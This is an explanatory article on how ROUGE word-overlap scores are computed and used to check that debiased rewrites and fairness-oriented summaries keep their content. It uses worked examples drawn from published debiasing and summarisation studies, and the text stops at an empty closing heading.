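# ROUGE overlap as a check that debiased text keeps its meaning

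## What is debiasing by rewriting, and what should survive it?

Debiasing a text means changing it to remove wording that treats a person or group unfairly. A person or a language model may have written the text, and the edit may change one word or every sentence. Whoever makes the edit usually wants the rest of the text to keep its meaning, so that a reference letter, for example, still describes the same person. Researchers often check this by counting the words and word sequences that the new version shares with the old one. The best-known family of such counts is ROUGE, which began as a way to grade automatic summaries.

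Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, give a good and a bad rewrite of the sentence "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company". Changing "mothers" to "parents" removes the suggestion that children are women's responsibility and keeps the rest of the meaning. Changing "mothers" to "children" also removes the gendered word, but the sentence now describes children working in the company. Both rewrites keep eleven of the original's twelve words, so a simple count of shared words gives them the same score.

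### Why people edit the output

The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) sorts debiasing methods by the stage at which they intervene. A developer can change what goes into a model, how it is trained, how the trained model picks its next word (decoding), or the finished output. Post-hoc rewriting is the last of these, and it edits the output without access to the model that wrote it.

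People debias by rewriting mainly because most of them have no other option. Users of many models can see the output but not the training data or the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Even with access, retraining is expensive, and Gallegos and colleagues warn that training on a small corrective dataset can damage what the model had already learned. Rewriting also works on text that no model wrote, such as job advertisements. Tokpo and Calders cite experiments by Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, who found in 2011 that wording an advertisement to favour one gender made the job less appealing to everyone else.

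### Four ways to rewrite

The smallest intervention swaps or deletes a word. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an editor made them more neutral. They trained their systems on the pairs where the editor had changed a single word. In the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician", one system replaced "exposed" with "described". "Exposed" presupposes that McCain is unprincipled, while "described" only reports that somebody thinks so. The systems did less well when there was no good substitute. They tended to delete the word or replace it with something vague. For example, a man's "exploitation of leased labor" became his "actions of leased labor", where the Wikipedia editor had written "use".

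Tokpo and Calders built a system that goes a step further by masking words and regenerating them. A classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) first labels a sentence as biased or not. A tool called LIME then estimates how much each word contributed to that label, and the system blanks out every word above a set weight. A language model fills the blanks from the surrounding words. This step can turn "mothers" into "children", since either word fits the gap. To prevent such changes, Tokpo and Calders add a numerical summary of the whole original sentence, trained so that it stays close to the original in content but a bias detector classes it as neutral. Given a comment hoping that "the man learned his lesson to slow down and buckle up", the system replaced "man" with "driver". The replacement is sensible, but it states outright that the man was driving, which readers of the original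 had to infer.

In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2025) studied a bias that a list of offensive words would not catch. Language models tend to describe men and white people in "agentic" terms, as people who lead and achieve, and to describe women and members of racial minorities in more "communal" terms, as warm and helpful. Wan and Chang trained a classifier on labelled sentences to tell the two apart, which it did about 92% of the time. Their selective rewriting method uses the classifier to mark each sentence of a finished text as agentic or communal, then asks a language model to edit phrases in the communal sentences only.

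They compared selective rewriting with adding a fairness instruction to the original request, which produces a new text rather than a rewrite. The test covered biographies, professor reviews and reference letters from each of three models, making nine combinations, with 96 prompts for each kind of text. They measured bias by how much the balance of agentic and communal sentences varied between demographic groups. Selective rewriting gave the lowest overall bias in five combinations and the fairness instruction in two. In the other two, the original text was the least biased. Selective rewriting increased bias in three of the nine combinations.

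The method targets its edits carefully, but the new wording can change the facts. In one example from Wan and Chang, the original review describes an accounting professor called Carmen who goes out of her way to make sure students keep up. In the rewrite, she does so "by implementing effective teaching strategies", and her "unique perspective" becomes "unique and strategic". The instructions given to the model encourage such changes. Their worked example takes a lawyer who is "warm and helpful to all her coworkers" and gives her "great leadership in her team" instead. These are different facts, and an employer would read them differently. The edit to Carmen's review did no harm in the experiment because the models had invented her and her teaching from a one-line prompt, but in a letter about a real person the same edit would be a false statement.

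The broadest approach is to give a language model the whole text and ask for a neutral version. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, then among the strongest models, using four variants of the prompt and 200 Wikipedia edits that human editors had flagged as biased. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. Excluding very common words, it made about 14 word changes per edit, compared with fewer than 4 for the editors, and it added more than it deleted, while the editors did the opposite. In one case the editor only deleted "unfortunately"; GPT-4 deleted it too and made many other changes. When the plainest prompt also told the model to change only what was necessary, the share of its removals that matched the editors' rose from 37% to 47%, but the share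 of the editors' removals that it also made fell from 77% to 67%.

Newer tools combine these approaches. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit whose models mark biased phrases, explain each one, suggest a replacement and write a full neutral version.

### What counts as bias, and what counts as content

"Bias" has two meanings in this work. Gallegos and colleagues study social bias, which is disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups, arising from historical and structural differences in power. In text, that covers stereotypes, derogatory language, misrepresentation and wording that excludes people. Pryzant and colleagues study subjective bias, where feeling, opinion or taste skews language that should be neutral. When they labelled 500 of their Wikipedia pairs by hand, only 11.7% involved assumptions about gender, race or another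 demographic category. Most of the rest involved loaded or one-sided phrasing, or words that subtly made a claim sound more or less believable. So a fair amount of the evidence on rewriting comes from text with slanted wording, and it may not fully apply to stereotypes.

Gallegos and colleagues use "debiased" for any output of a debiasing technique, whether or not the technique worked, so a debiased text can still be biased.

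Content preservation is how much of the information that the editor did not mean to change stays the same in the rewrite. Content drift is an unintended change, loss or addition of information. Human editors cause it too. In one of the Wikipedia pairs, an editor changed "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" to "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity". The edit removed the gender bias in "his", but it also unnecessarily weakened the claim by changing "usually" to "often".

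The definition depends heavily on what the editor meant to change, which is sometimes disputed. Ashkinaze and colleagues examined a Wikipedia passage that said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The human editor changed this to "treats", while one version by GPT-4 said the clinic "claims to treat" them. Ashkinaze and colleagues roughly take the view that the original wording gave the clinic unearned credibility, so GPT-4 removed a bias and the editor made it worse. But the original could also be read as a plain statement of what the clinic does, in which case GPT-4 added a doubt that was not there. Measures of similarity between the two texts, such as ROUGE, cannot show which reading is right.

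In their survey, Gallegos and colleagues call the choice of which outputs to rewrite "a subjective and value-laden decision". They worry that a system may flag some groups' ways of writing more than others', and that removing references to identity can erase important context. Even in the good rewrite of the kid-friendly event, "parents" would be wrong if the company had put the event on specifically for mothers.

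Quoted speech raises the same difficulty. In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, models labelled as biased a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. The report was accurate, so softening the word would have misrepresented the advertisement. Pryzant and colleagues suggest combining rewriting with fact-checking, since a true presupposition is not a subjective one. Radwan and colleagues instead present their toolkit as an assistant for human reviewers, who can contest its proposals.

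### Three questions for every rewrite

Studies of rewriting mostly evaluate whether the rewrite is less biased, keeps the same content, and is fluent. These criteria need to be checked together, because a system can do very well on one by failing another. For example, a system that returns the original text unchanged preserves its content perfectly but removes no bias.

Tokpo and Calders ran into the opposite failure. In a side experiment, they tried to disguise the gender of women writing online reviews. They also tested a version of their system without the numerical summary of the original text, and it repeatedly replaced words typical of women with "pistol". The classifier labeled 84.2% of this version's reviews as men's, compared with 43.2% for the full system. The content score, which compared numerical representations of the original and rewritten texts, was 96.62%, only slightly below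 the full system's 99.05%.

The studies differ mainly in who or what answers the questions:

| Study | Less biased? | Same content? | Fluent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pryzant and colleagues | Raters compare original and rewrite | Raters score from "identical" to "totally different" | Raters compare original and rewrite |
| Tokpo and Calders | A separate classifier labels the rewrite | Embedding similarity to the original | A small language model scores how predictable the wording is |
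| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Raters pick the more neutral of two rewrites | Raters say whether each rewrite added or removed information | Raters pick the more fluent rewrite |
| Radwan and colleagues | Model judge | ROUGE-L, length ratio and a model judge | Model judge, as part of overall quality |

Human readers are the natural judges of content, but there are never enough of them. Ashkinaze and colleagues generated 800 rewrites, then paid 147 people to make ten comparisons each. This took a median of 19 minutes per person and covered only 44 of the 200 original edits. Pryzant and colleagues used 1,800 raters to assess 200 sentences from books, headlines and speeches. A developer who wants a new score after every change to a system cannot recruit raters each time, and neither can a newsroom that runs a rewriting tool on everything it publishes.

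Word overlap was already available as a measure. Many researchers had approached debiasing as a kind of translation, from biased English into neutral English, and machine translation had a standard overlap score called BLEU. Overlap scores need no training or human labels, take very little compute, and give the same result every time. They also suited the edits researchers were studying. Sentences in the Wikipedia corpus average 28 words, of which the editor revised about four. Pryzant and colleagues had discarded any revision that changed more than half the words, and had used BLEU itself to match each sentence with its later version. In a collection built this way, a faithful rewrite looks very much like its original. GPT-4's rewrites made more than three times as many changes as the editors' did, so the assumption that a faithful rewrite resembles its original fits them much less well.

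Researchers can check in several ways whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. Overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and sequences of consecutive words (n-grams) that two texts share. Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and measures how close the vectors are. An entailment check uses a model to judge whether one text follows from the other or contradicts it. A model judge is a language model that rates a rewrite on a stated scale, much as a human rater would.

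Many evaluations use more than one measure. Radwan and colleagues tested two versions of their model on news text and reported scores from a model judge alongside ROUGE-L, a ROUGE variant based on the longest sequence of words two texts share. The two versions scored almost the same on ROUGE-L, at 0.71 and 0.72. Their rates of fabricated content, measured on individual phrase edits rather than full rewrites, were 5.3% and 3.6%.

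## How is ROUGE computed between an original and its rewrite?

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in the 2004 paper *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*. Lin designed it as a cheap substitute for human grading of automatic summaries. A person and a system each summarise the same news articles, and ROUGE measures how much of the wording in the person's summary, called the reference text, also appears in the system's. The score is "recall-oriented" because the main concern was how much of the reference text the system had covered.

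Two people rarely summarise an article in the same words, so a system's score depends partly on whose summary its output is compared with. *References Matter* (2025) calls this variation a significant challenge for evaluating summaries.

Researchers who study rewriting use the original text as the reference, where Lin used a human summary. For example, in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) uses a system that edits climate change messages that language models wrote for different audiences, such as men and women, to make their framing more alike. The system accepts an edit only if the ROUGE-L score between the new and old versions is high enough. There is only one original, so nobody has to choose between reference texts. But the original contains the wording that the editor wants to remove, so a good rewrite should not match it completely.

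### The formulas

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams that the original and its rewrite share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, so a 14-word sentence has 14 items to match for ROUGE-1 and 13 for ROUGE-2. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts, so if "really" appears twice in the original and once in the rewrite, that makes one match.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

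| Score | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-N | Shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the original | Shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the rewrite |
| ROUGE-L | Length of longest common subsequence ÷ words in the original | Length of longest common subsequence ÷ words in the rewrite |

F1 combines the two columns into one number:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone. His formula for ROUGE-L lets the user set the weight of recall relative to precision, and F1 is the version that weights them equally.

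To find the length of the longest common subsequence, a program fills in a grid with a row for each word of the original and a column for each word of the rewrite. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence up to that point in both texts. Where the row's word and the column's word are the same, the program adds one to the number diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise it copies the larger of the numbers above and to the left. The bottom right cell holds the length for the full texts.

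The documentation for Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a widely used free package, has an example where ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L differ. It compares "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" with "The quick brown dog jumps on the log". The sentences share six words, counting "the" twice, so ROUGE-1 recall is 6/9 and precision is 6/8. But "dog" comes after "jumps" in one sentence and before it in the other. The longest series of shared words in the same order is "the quick brown jumps the", which has five words, so ROUGE-L recall is 5/9 and precision is 5/8.

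When the original is the reference, low recall means the rewrite has lost some of the original's words, and low precision means it contains words the original did not have. Replacing a word lowers both recall and precision.

In *Detect and Perturb*, He, Majumder and McAuley (2021) tested ways of hiding a student's gender or nationality in reference letters for a graduate programme. One letter contained the sentence "Apart from her studies she has also taken keen interest in extracurricular activities". Letters about American students mentioned extracurricular activities more often than letters about, for example, Chinese students, so a rule-based system deleted "extracurricular". The rewrite keeps 12 of the original's 13 words, so ROUGE-1 recall is 12/13, or 0.92. It adds no words, so precision is 1, and F1 is 0.96. The researchers point out that the deletion leaves it unclear what kind of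 activities the writer meant.

F1 alone does not show whether a rewriter removed words or added them. For ROUGE-1, F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. If the original has 30 words, a rewrite that keeps them all and adds 15 more has an F1 of 60/75, or 0.8. A rewrite that drops ten words and adds nothing has an F1 of 40/50, which is also 0.8. In a reference letter, the longer version might contain invented achievements, while the shorter one might leave out real ones. Recall and precision distinguish the two, since the longer version has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67, and the shorter has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1.

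Anyone who knows F1 and the length ratio for a pair of texts can work out both recall and precision, because recall divided by precision always equals the length of the rewrite divided by the length of the original. Radwan and colleagues report average length ratios of 1.00 and 0.99 alongside their ROUGE-L scores, so recall and precision were probably close to each other on average, although individual rewrites could still have been longer or shorter than their originals.

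### Rewriting one sentence about a student

Another letter in the study by He and colleagues describes a student's teaching in a 14-word sentence: "Her course really attracted others, that made this lovely girl really popular in classroom". The researchers measured overlap with BLEU rather than ROUGE, but they print the rewrites, so readers can calculate the ROUGE scores by hand.

The rule-based system replaces words using a fixed list, such as "girl" with "person". The back-translation system translates the sentence into French and back into English. Weighted decoding makes a language model less likely to use words that a classifier has flagged as signs of gender. DEPEN, which He and colleagues developed, masks the flagged words and steers the model towards replacements that do not reveal gender.

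| System | Words replaced | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | her → their, girl → person | 12/14 = 0.86 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Back-translation | that → which, classroom → class | 12/14 = 0.86 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| DEPEN | her → this, really → instantly, lovely → young, girl → student, popular → shine | 9/14 = 0.64 | 5/13 = 0.38 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
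| Weighted decoding | her → the, really → instantly, lovely → young, girl → man, popular → active | 9/14 = 0.64 | 5/13 = 0.38 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

Every rewrite has 14 words, like the original, so each one's recall, precision and F1 are equal. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are also equal because none of the systems reordered the words they kept.

DEPEN's rewrite uses "this" twice, first in its opening, "This course instantly attracted others", and again later. The original has only one "this", so only one of them counts as a match. The nine matching words are "course", "attracted", "others", "that", "made", "this", "really", "in" and "classroom".

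ROUGE-2 falls faster because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs of adjacent words. When the rule-based system changed "girl", it broke both "lovely girl" and "girl really". Changing "her" broke only one pair, because it is the first word.

The rule-based and back-translation rewrites get the same scores, even though the back-translated sentence still contains "her" and "girl". DEPEN and weighted decoding also tie, although weighted decoding changed the girl to a young man. As with "parents" and "children" in the kid-friendly event example, each replaced word lowers the score by the same amount.

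The classifier flagged "her", "lovely", "girl" and "popular" in the original. A rewrite that replaced only those four words would score 10/14, or 0.71, on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. To score higher, a rewrite has to keep at least one of them. The rule-based system kept "lovely" and "popular", and back-translation kept all four. DEPEN scored below 0.71 because it also changed "really" to "instantly", which has nothing to do with gender.

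He and colleagues object that the weighted decoding version changes the meaning by replacing "popular" with "active". The same objection arguably applies to DEPEN's "shine", since a student can shine in class without being popular.

The DEPEN paper includes other rewrites of the same sentence, and the one with the highest overlap is among the least useful. A system trained to hide gender from a classifier changed only "lovely" to "excited". Its rewrite scores 13/14, or 0.93, on ROUGE-1, but it keeps "her" and "girl" and describes the student differently. A version of DEPEN without the masking step produced a sentence that begins "A class almost one third time I got on the topic". It shares only the word "classroom" with the original, so its recall is 0.07 and its precision 0.05. ROUGE is good at detecting failures like this, but it is much less informative about rewrites that differ by a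 few words.

### Settings that change the score

The formulas do not specify what counts as a word or when two words are the same. The software sets these rules, and the user can often change them.

Capital letters and word endings can greatly affect a ROUGE score. Hugging Face's version, another popular tool, ignores capital letters, according to its *Metric Card for ROUGE*. It can also apply a stemmer, which strips word endings so that "career" and "careers" match, but this is off by default. One Wikipedia edit changed "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" to "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity". If capitals count, the sentences share only "mired", "in" and "obscurity", and the ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.32. Ignoring capitals adds "lead" and raises the score to 0.42. Stemming also matches "programmer", "spends" and "career" with their counterparts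 in the rewrite, which raises it to 0.74.

Stemming matters particularly in gender debiasing, because changing "she leads" to "they lead" alters the verb as well as the pronoun. With a stemmer, only the pronoun counts as a change. However, stemming does not change any of the scores in the table for the sentence about the popular student.

**Tokenisation** splits a text into words. By default, the tool documented in Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* replaces everything except letters and digits with spaces, then splits the text at the spaces. Users can supply a different method, which Hugging Face recommends especially for languages that do not use the Latin alphabet.

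If the software splits only at spaces, punctuation stays attached to words. One of the rewrites that He and colleagues print is identical to the weighted decoding sentence except that it lacks the final full stop. Splitting at spaces makes "classroom" and "classroom." different words, so the rewrite's ROUGE-1 score falls from 9/14 to 8/14. In the sentence about extracurricular activities, DEPEN changed "extracurricular" to "social/cultural" and "studies" to "coursework". Precision is 11/13 (0.85) if "social/cultural" counts as one word and 11/14 (0.79) if it counts as two.

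**Stop words.** Lin's program could also skip about 600 very common words, known as stop words. Google left this option out of its package, partly because the list contained words that matter for some tasks, such as numbers and the names of days and months. Stop-word lists usually also contain pronouns, which many gender edits change. If the software skips "her", "their", "this", "that", "which", "the" and "in", the change from "her" to "their" no longer affects the score. ROUGE-1 then rises from 0.86 to 0.90 for the rule-based and back-translated sentences and falls from 0.64 to 0.60 for the other two in the table.

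ROUGE-L has two versions for texts with more than one sentence, which Google's package calls rougeL and rougeLsum. The first treats the whole text as one sequence of words. The second treats each line as a sentence and compares every sentence of the original with every sentence of the rewrite. For each original sentence, it counts the words that belong to a longest common subsequence with at least one of the rewrite's sentences.

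If an original has two sentences of ten words each, with no word repeated, and a rewriter only swaps their order, the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts is one sentence. rougeL is therefore 10/20, or 0.5. If each sentence is on its own line, rougeLsum is 1. If the text has no line breaks and the user doesn't set the software to split it into sentences, rougeLsum treats it as a single sentence and also gives 0.5. When a paper reports only "ROUGE-L", the score could be from either version.

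ROUGE can be reported as recall, precision or F1. Google Cloud describes the ROUGE score in its evaluation service as recall. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026), which had language models rewrite sentences in autistic and neurotypical personas, reports F1 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. In the example of the 30-word text that grew to 45 words, recall would be 1 and F1 would be 0.8. Recall alone is therefore a poor check on rewrites by language models that tend to add material, as GPT-4 did in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

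Hugging Face returns one number for each kind of ROUGE, but its documentation does not specify whether that number is precision, recall or F1. One of its examples compares "hello goodbye" with the reference "goodbye" and gives a ROUGE-1 score of 0.5. That is the precision, since one of the two words matches; F1 would be 0.67. Another example averages the scores of two short texts and gives 0.8333, which fits F1 but not precision or recall.

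Most studies report one score for a whole collection of texts, and Hugging Face's tool averages the scores by default. An average of 0.9 over ten letters could mean that every letter changed a little, or that nine stayed the same and the tenth shares no words with its original. Google's package can calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the scores. The interval estimates how much the average might vary with a different set of texts, but researchers still have to check the individual scores to find a letter like the tenth.

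Many papers do not report these choices. For *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that they routinely left out important settings, so nobody could reproduce most of the scores. He also found that thousands of papers had used nonstandard packages with errors that produced wrong scores. Authors rarely name their software, so readers usually cannot tell which results are affected. Google's Python package aims to reproduce the results of Lin's program, and Google warns that some other Python versions give different results.

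Recent work on debiasing has the same problem. Radwan and colleagues describe their ROUGE-L score only as "lexical overlap" on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper, they do not name the ROUGE software or say whether they used stemming or whether the score is recall, precision or F1, although the toolkit's code is public. The comparison between their own two models is still fair if they scored both with the same program. Comparing their 0.72 with a score from another paper would be much harder, since stemming alone raised the Wikipedia pair's score from 0.42 to 0.74.

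## Which two texts are compared in fairness studies, and what does the score then mean?

ROUGE scores from two papers can measure different things, even when the software and settings are the same, because researchers compare different pairs of texts. A source-based score compares a system's output with the text it started from, while a reference-based score compares the output with a text that people wrote or approved. Some fairness researchers instead compare two outputs with each other. Depending on the pair, a score of 0.7 could mean that a system left most of a text unchanged or that a model gives similar answers about men and women.

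### A rewrite and its original

Radwan and colleagues tested their toolkit, UnBias-Plus, on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples of news text from the BABE collection. They compared two open models from the Qwen family, with about 8 billion and 4 billion weights, which they had trained to find and rewrite biased phrases. They used GPT-4o-mini as the model judge.

| Measure | Larger model | Smaller model |
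|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, biased samples | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Bias removed, according to the judge | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Fabricated content in phrase edits | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| Biased words that the model marked | 71% | 85% |
| Median score for handling unbiased samples, out of 5 | 5 | 2 |

The two models have similar ROUGE-L scores but behave quite differently. The smaller one found more of the biased words. It also fabricated more often, perhaps partly because it attempted harder edits.

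The biggest difference is on the unbiased samples. The Vector Institute, the Toronto research centre that built the toolkit, explains on its leaderboard that a 5 means the model classified a text as unbiased and left it unchanged, while a 2 means it labelled the text as biased. A median of 2 suggests that the smaller model wrongly labelled at least half of the unbiased samples as biased. Radwan and colleagues report ROUGE-L only for the biased samples, although a score against the original is easiest to interpret when the text needs no editing. The correct output is then the original itself, and any score below 1 indicates an unnecessary change. For a biased text, the right score is below 1 by an unknown amount.

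The paper does not name the two texts it compares. One is probably the original, since the length ratio reported beside the ROUGE score divides the rewrite's length by the original's. But human rewrites were also available. According to the Vector Institute's FAQ, each training article comes with a neutral version written by a person, and the leaderboard scores overall rewrite quality by comparing the model's version with a human one. The leaderboard describes a test of 300 samples rather than the paper's 350, so its definitions may not match the paper's exactly.

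The meaning of a ROUGE-L score depends on whether the debiased text is compared with the original or with a human rewrite. In an example from the Vector Institute's online demo, the toolkit changes "The committee described the applicant as bossy" to "The committee described the applicant as authoritative". This keeps six of seven words, so ROUGE-L against the original is 0.86. If a human editor had also chosen "authoritative", ROUGE-L against the human version would be 1. The unedited sentence would score 1 against the original and 0.86 against the human version, so a system that changes nothing gets a high score either way. Radwan and colleagues mark higher ROUGE-L as better, which makes some sense if the comparison is with a human rewrite but not if it is with the original.

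The rewrites were about as long as the originals, so if they were scored against the originals, 0.72 means that roughly 28 of every 100 words fell outside the longest shared sequence. In the Wikipedia sentences that Pryzant and colleagues collected, human editors revised about 14 of every 100 words. Because the texts are different, the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that UnBias-Plus edited too much, but its changes could easily include both useful edits and invented content.

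### A fair summary and a human summary

Researchers who study fairness in summaries have often used ROUGE as Lin intended, with human summaries as the reference texts. An early example, *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018), studied systems that summarise a collection of tweets by picking some of them. These systems keep each tweet's wording, so there is no content drift within a tweet, but they can be unfair in whose tweets they pick. In a collection about the allergy drug Claritin, women mentioned serious side effects such as heart palpitations and men did not. A summary with too few tweets by women could leave out these warnings.

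Eight existing algorithms often under-represented one group or another, so Dash and colleagues built their own, called FairSumm. It looks for the set of 50 tweets, S, with the highest value of

F(S) = λ₁ × coverage(S) + λ₂ × diversity(S)

Coverage measures how similar the chosen tweets are to the whole collection. To calculate diversity, the program sorts the tweets into clusters of similar ones, adds up the value of the chosen tweets in each cluster, takes the square root of each total, and sums the results. Because of the square root, a second tweet from the same cluster adds less than the first, which discourages repetition. The two λs set the weights of coverage and diversity. The program enforces fairness by limiting the number of tweets from each group. For equal representation of men and women, the limit is 25 each. For proportional representation, the limits match each group's share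 of the collection.

Three people independently made their own selections from each collection, and the researchers averaged FairSumm's ROUGE scores against the three. These are the F1 scores for ROUGE-1:

| Collection | No fairness limit | Equal representation | Proportional representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.568 |
| #MeToo | 0.569 | 0.613 | 0.648 |
| 2016 US election | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.490 |

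The fairness limits raised the score every time. Results were mixed when the researchers reordered the rankings from older algorithms to balance the groups. On the Claritin tweets, equal representation lowered LexRank's score from 0.393 to 0.370 but raised that of SummaRuNNer, a neural network, from 0.375 to 0.410. Dash and colleagues conclude that fairness does little harm to summary quality, as measured by ROUGE.

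The result depends on the three people who made the reference summaries. Dash and colleagues suggest that proportional summaries scored best because these people had represented the different opinions roughly in proportion without being asked to. If they had mostly picked tweets by men, a fair summary would probably have scored worse than an unfair one. A summary can also score well without being fair. On the #MeToo tweets, SummaRuNNer scored 0.636 without any fairness limit, compared with 0.613 for FairSumm with equal representation. SummaRuNNer's summary had 23 tweets by women and 27 by men, although women had written 56% of the collection.

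Some of the same researchers later asked readers to judge fairness. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) took 50 tweets about the election and 50 about #MeToo, and used FairSumm to make 21 summaries, each containing 15 tweets. They chose the imbalance in advance, so that one summary, for example, had 12 pro-Republican tweets, three neutral ones and no pro-Democratic ones. Six readers, who didn't know who had written the tweets, rated every summary on a four-point scale from "very fair" to "very unfair".

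Ratings of the election summaries followed the balance between the parties, but ratings of the #MeToo summaries had no clear relationship to the balance between men and women. Readers could usually infer a writer's politics from a tweet about the election, but apparently not a writer's gender from a tweet about #MeToo, so they judged the #MeToo summaries mainly by whether they included the different opinions.

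To calculate ROUGE, the researchers asked other people to pick the 15 most important tweets. They recruited 15 left-leaning and 15 right-leaning Americans for the election, and five men and five women for #MeToo. The summary with 12 pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones scored about the same as one with six of each. Averaging may explain this, because a one-sided summary may closely match the selections of people on that side, while a balanced summary partly matches everyone's.

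Shandilya and colleagues also calculated the correlation (1 is a perfect match) between ROUGE-1 and the share of readers who rated a summary "very fair". It was 0.51 and 0.61 for two batches of election summaries and 0.64 for #MeToo. For their own measure, the six readers listed the opinions in the original tweets and scored how well each summary represented each opinion. The researchers turned these scores into a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, so a summary with very uneven coverage got a high bias score. This score had correlations of 0.84, 0.74 and 0.94 with the share of readers who rated a summary "very unfair".

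The comparison is not decisive, because each batch had only six to eight summaries, and a correlation of 0.51 among seven summaries could easily arise by chance. The same six readers also supplied both the fairness ratings and the judgements used in the new measure, which probably made the ratings and the measure agree more. The near-identical ROUGE scores for the one-sided and balanced election summaries are better evidence that ROUGE misses this kind of bias.

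More recent work measures quality and fairness separately. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which examines political bias in summaries of several news articles, reports ROUGE alongside separate measures of political balance, neutral wording and the treatment of people and organisations. Changing whether a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first typically changed ROUGE-1 by less than 0.02, so the summaries stayed about equally close to the reference texts, but their slant could still have changed. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) compared pairs of summaries from before and after models were trained to be fairer, and found no effect on quality.

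### Answers about two groups

ROUGE can also compare what a model writes about one group with what it writes about another. Bouchard (2024) proposed Counterfactual ROUGE-L for this purpose in *Bring Your Own Prompts*. The tester writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as "What did he do next" and "What did she do next", and collects the model's answers. The score is the ROUGE-L F1 between the two answers in each pair, averaged over all pairs. Neither answer is an original or a reference text, and swapping them doesn't change the score.

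Bouchard recommends masking words that refer to the group before calculating the score. For example, the answers "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" share five of seven words in order, so they score 0.71. If the software replaces all four pronouns with the same placeholder, the answers score 1, which is the right result because the model treated the two people identically.

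A high score means that the model used similar wording for both groups, but the model may have lost content from the original texts. If a model summarises two versions of a conversation, one about a man and one about a woman, and leaves the same important fact out of both, the summaries can still score 1.

Similar treatment is not always desirable. Bouchard contrasts career guidance, which should not depend on a student's gender, with medical advice, which sometimes should depend on a patient's sex because some screening tests are only for one sex. He recommends leaving the score out for medical advice.

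Bouchard tested five models from OpenAI and Google on five sets of prompts, with about 25,000 answers from each model for each set. Average scores were highest when the models summarised dialogues, at 0.59 to 0.64, and lowest for open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as a..." and "The woman should work as a...", at 0.20 to 0.29. He takes the low scores as a sign that models systematically respond differently to different groups.

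Two answers about what the same man should do for work might share few words, because there are many ways to finish such a sentence and models choose their words partly at random. To show that changing the group affects the answers, a tester would need to know how similar the answers are when the group stays the same.

A higher score can also go with less equal treatment. On prompts about gender stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32 on Counterfactual ROUGE-L and GPT-4o scored 0.28, so GPT-4o-mini's wording was slightly more consistent. But the positive or negative tone of its answers differed much more between men and women. It scored 0.137 on a measure of this difference, where 0 means no difference, and GPT-4o scored 0.043.

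A small demonstration in *SCOPE* (2026), a dataset of paired prompts about different groups, gives another reason for caution. The researchers put five pairs of questions mentioning race or colour to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured the overlap between answers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The overlap was modest, although the answers told a broadly similar story with some differences in explanation and emphasis. A count of shared words cannot separate differences that matter from harmless variation.

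*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects several answers about each group to account for random variation. Its method, FiSCo, splits each answer into separate claims and uses entailment to check whether the other answers support them. It then tests statistically whether answers about different groups are less alike than answers about the same group.

The FiSCo paper tested its method against others on 82 questions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten answers for one invented person and a third set for a different person. Each method then had to identify the two sets written for the same person. FiSCo's rate of agreement with the correct answer was 0.70, compared with 0.67 for Counterfactual BLEU and 0.65 for Counterfactual ROUGE-L. A toxicity score, which had almost nothing to detect in these polite answers, reached 0.51.

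FiSCo's lead is fairly small, and the test measures only how well each method detects a difference. Somebody still has to decide whether the difference is justified. In Xu and colleagues' example, the woman is a recent graduate with excellent grades and the man is middle-aged with more than ten years of work experience, so good career advice for them should differ.

### A summary and its source

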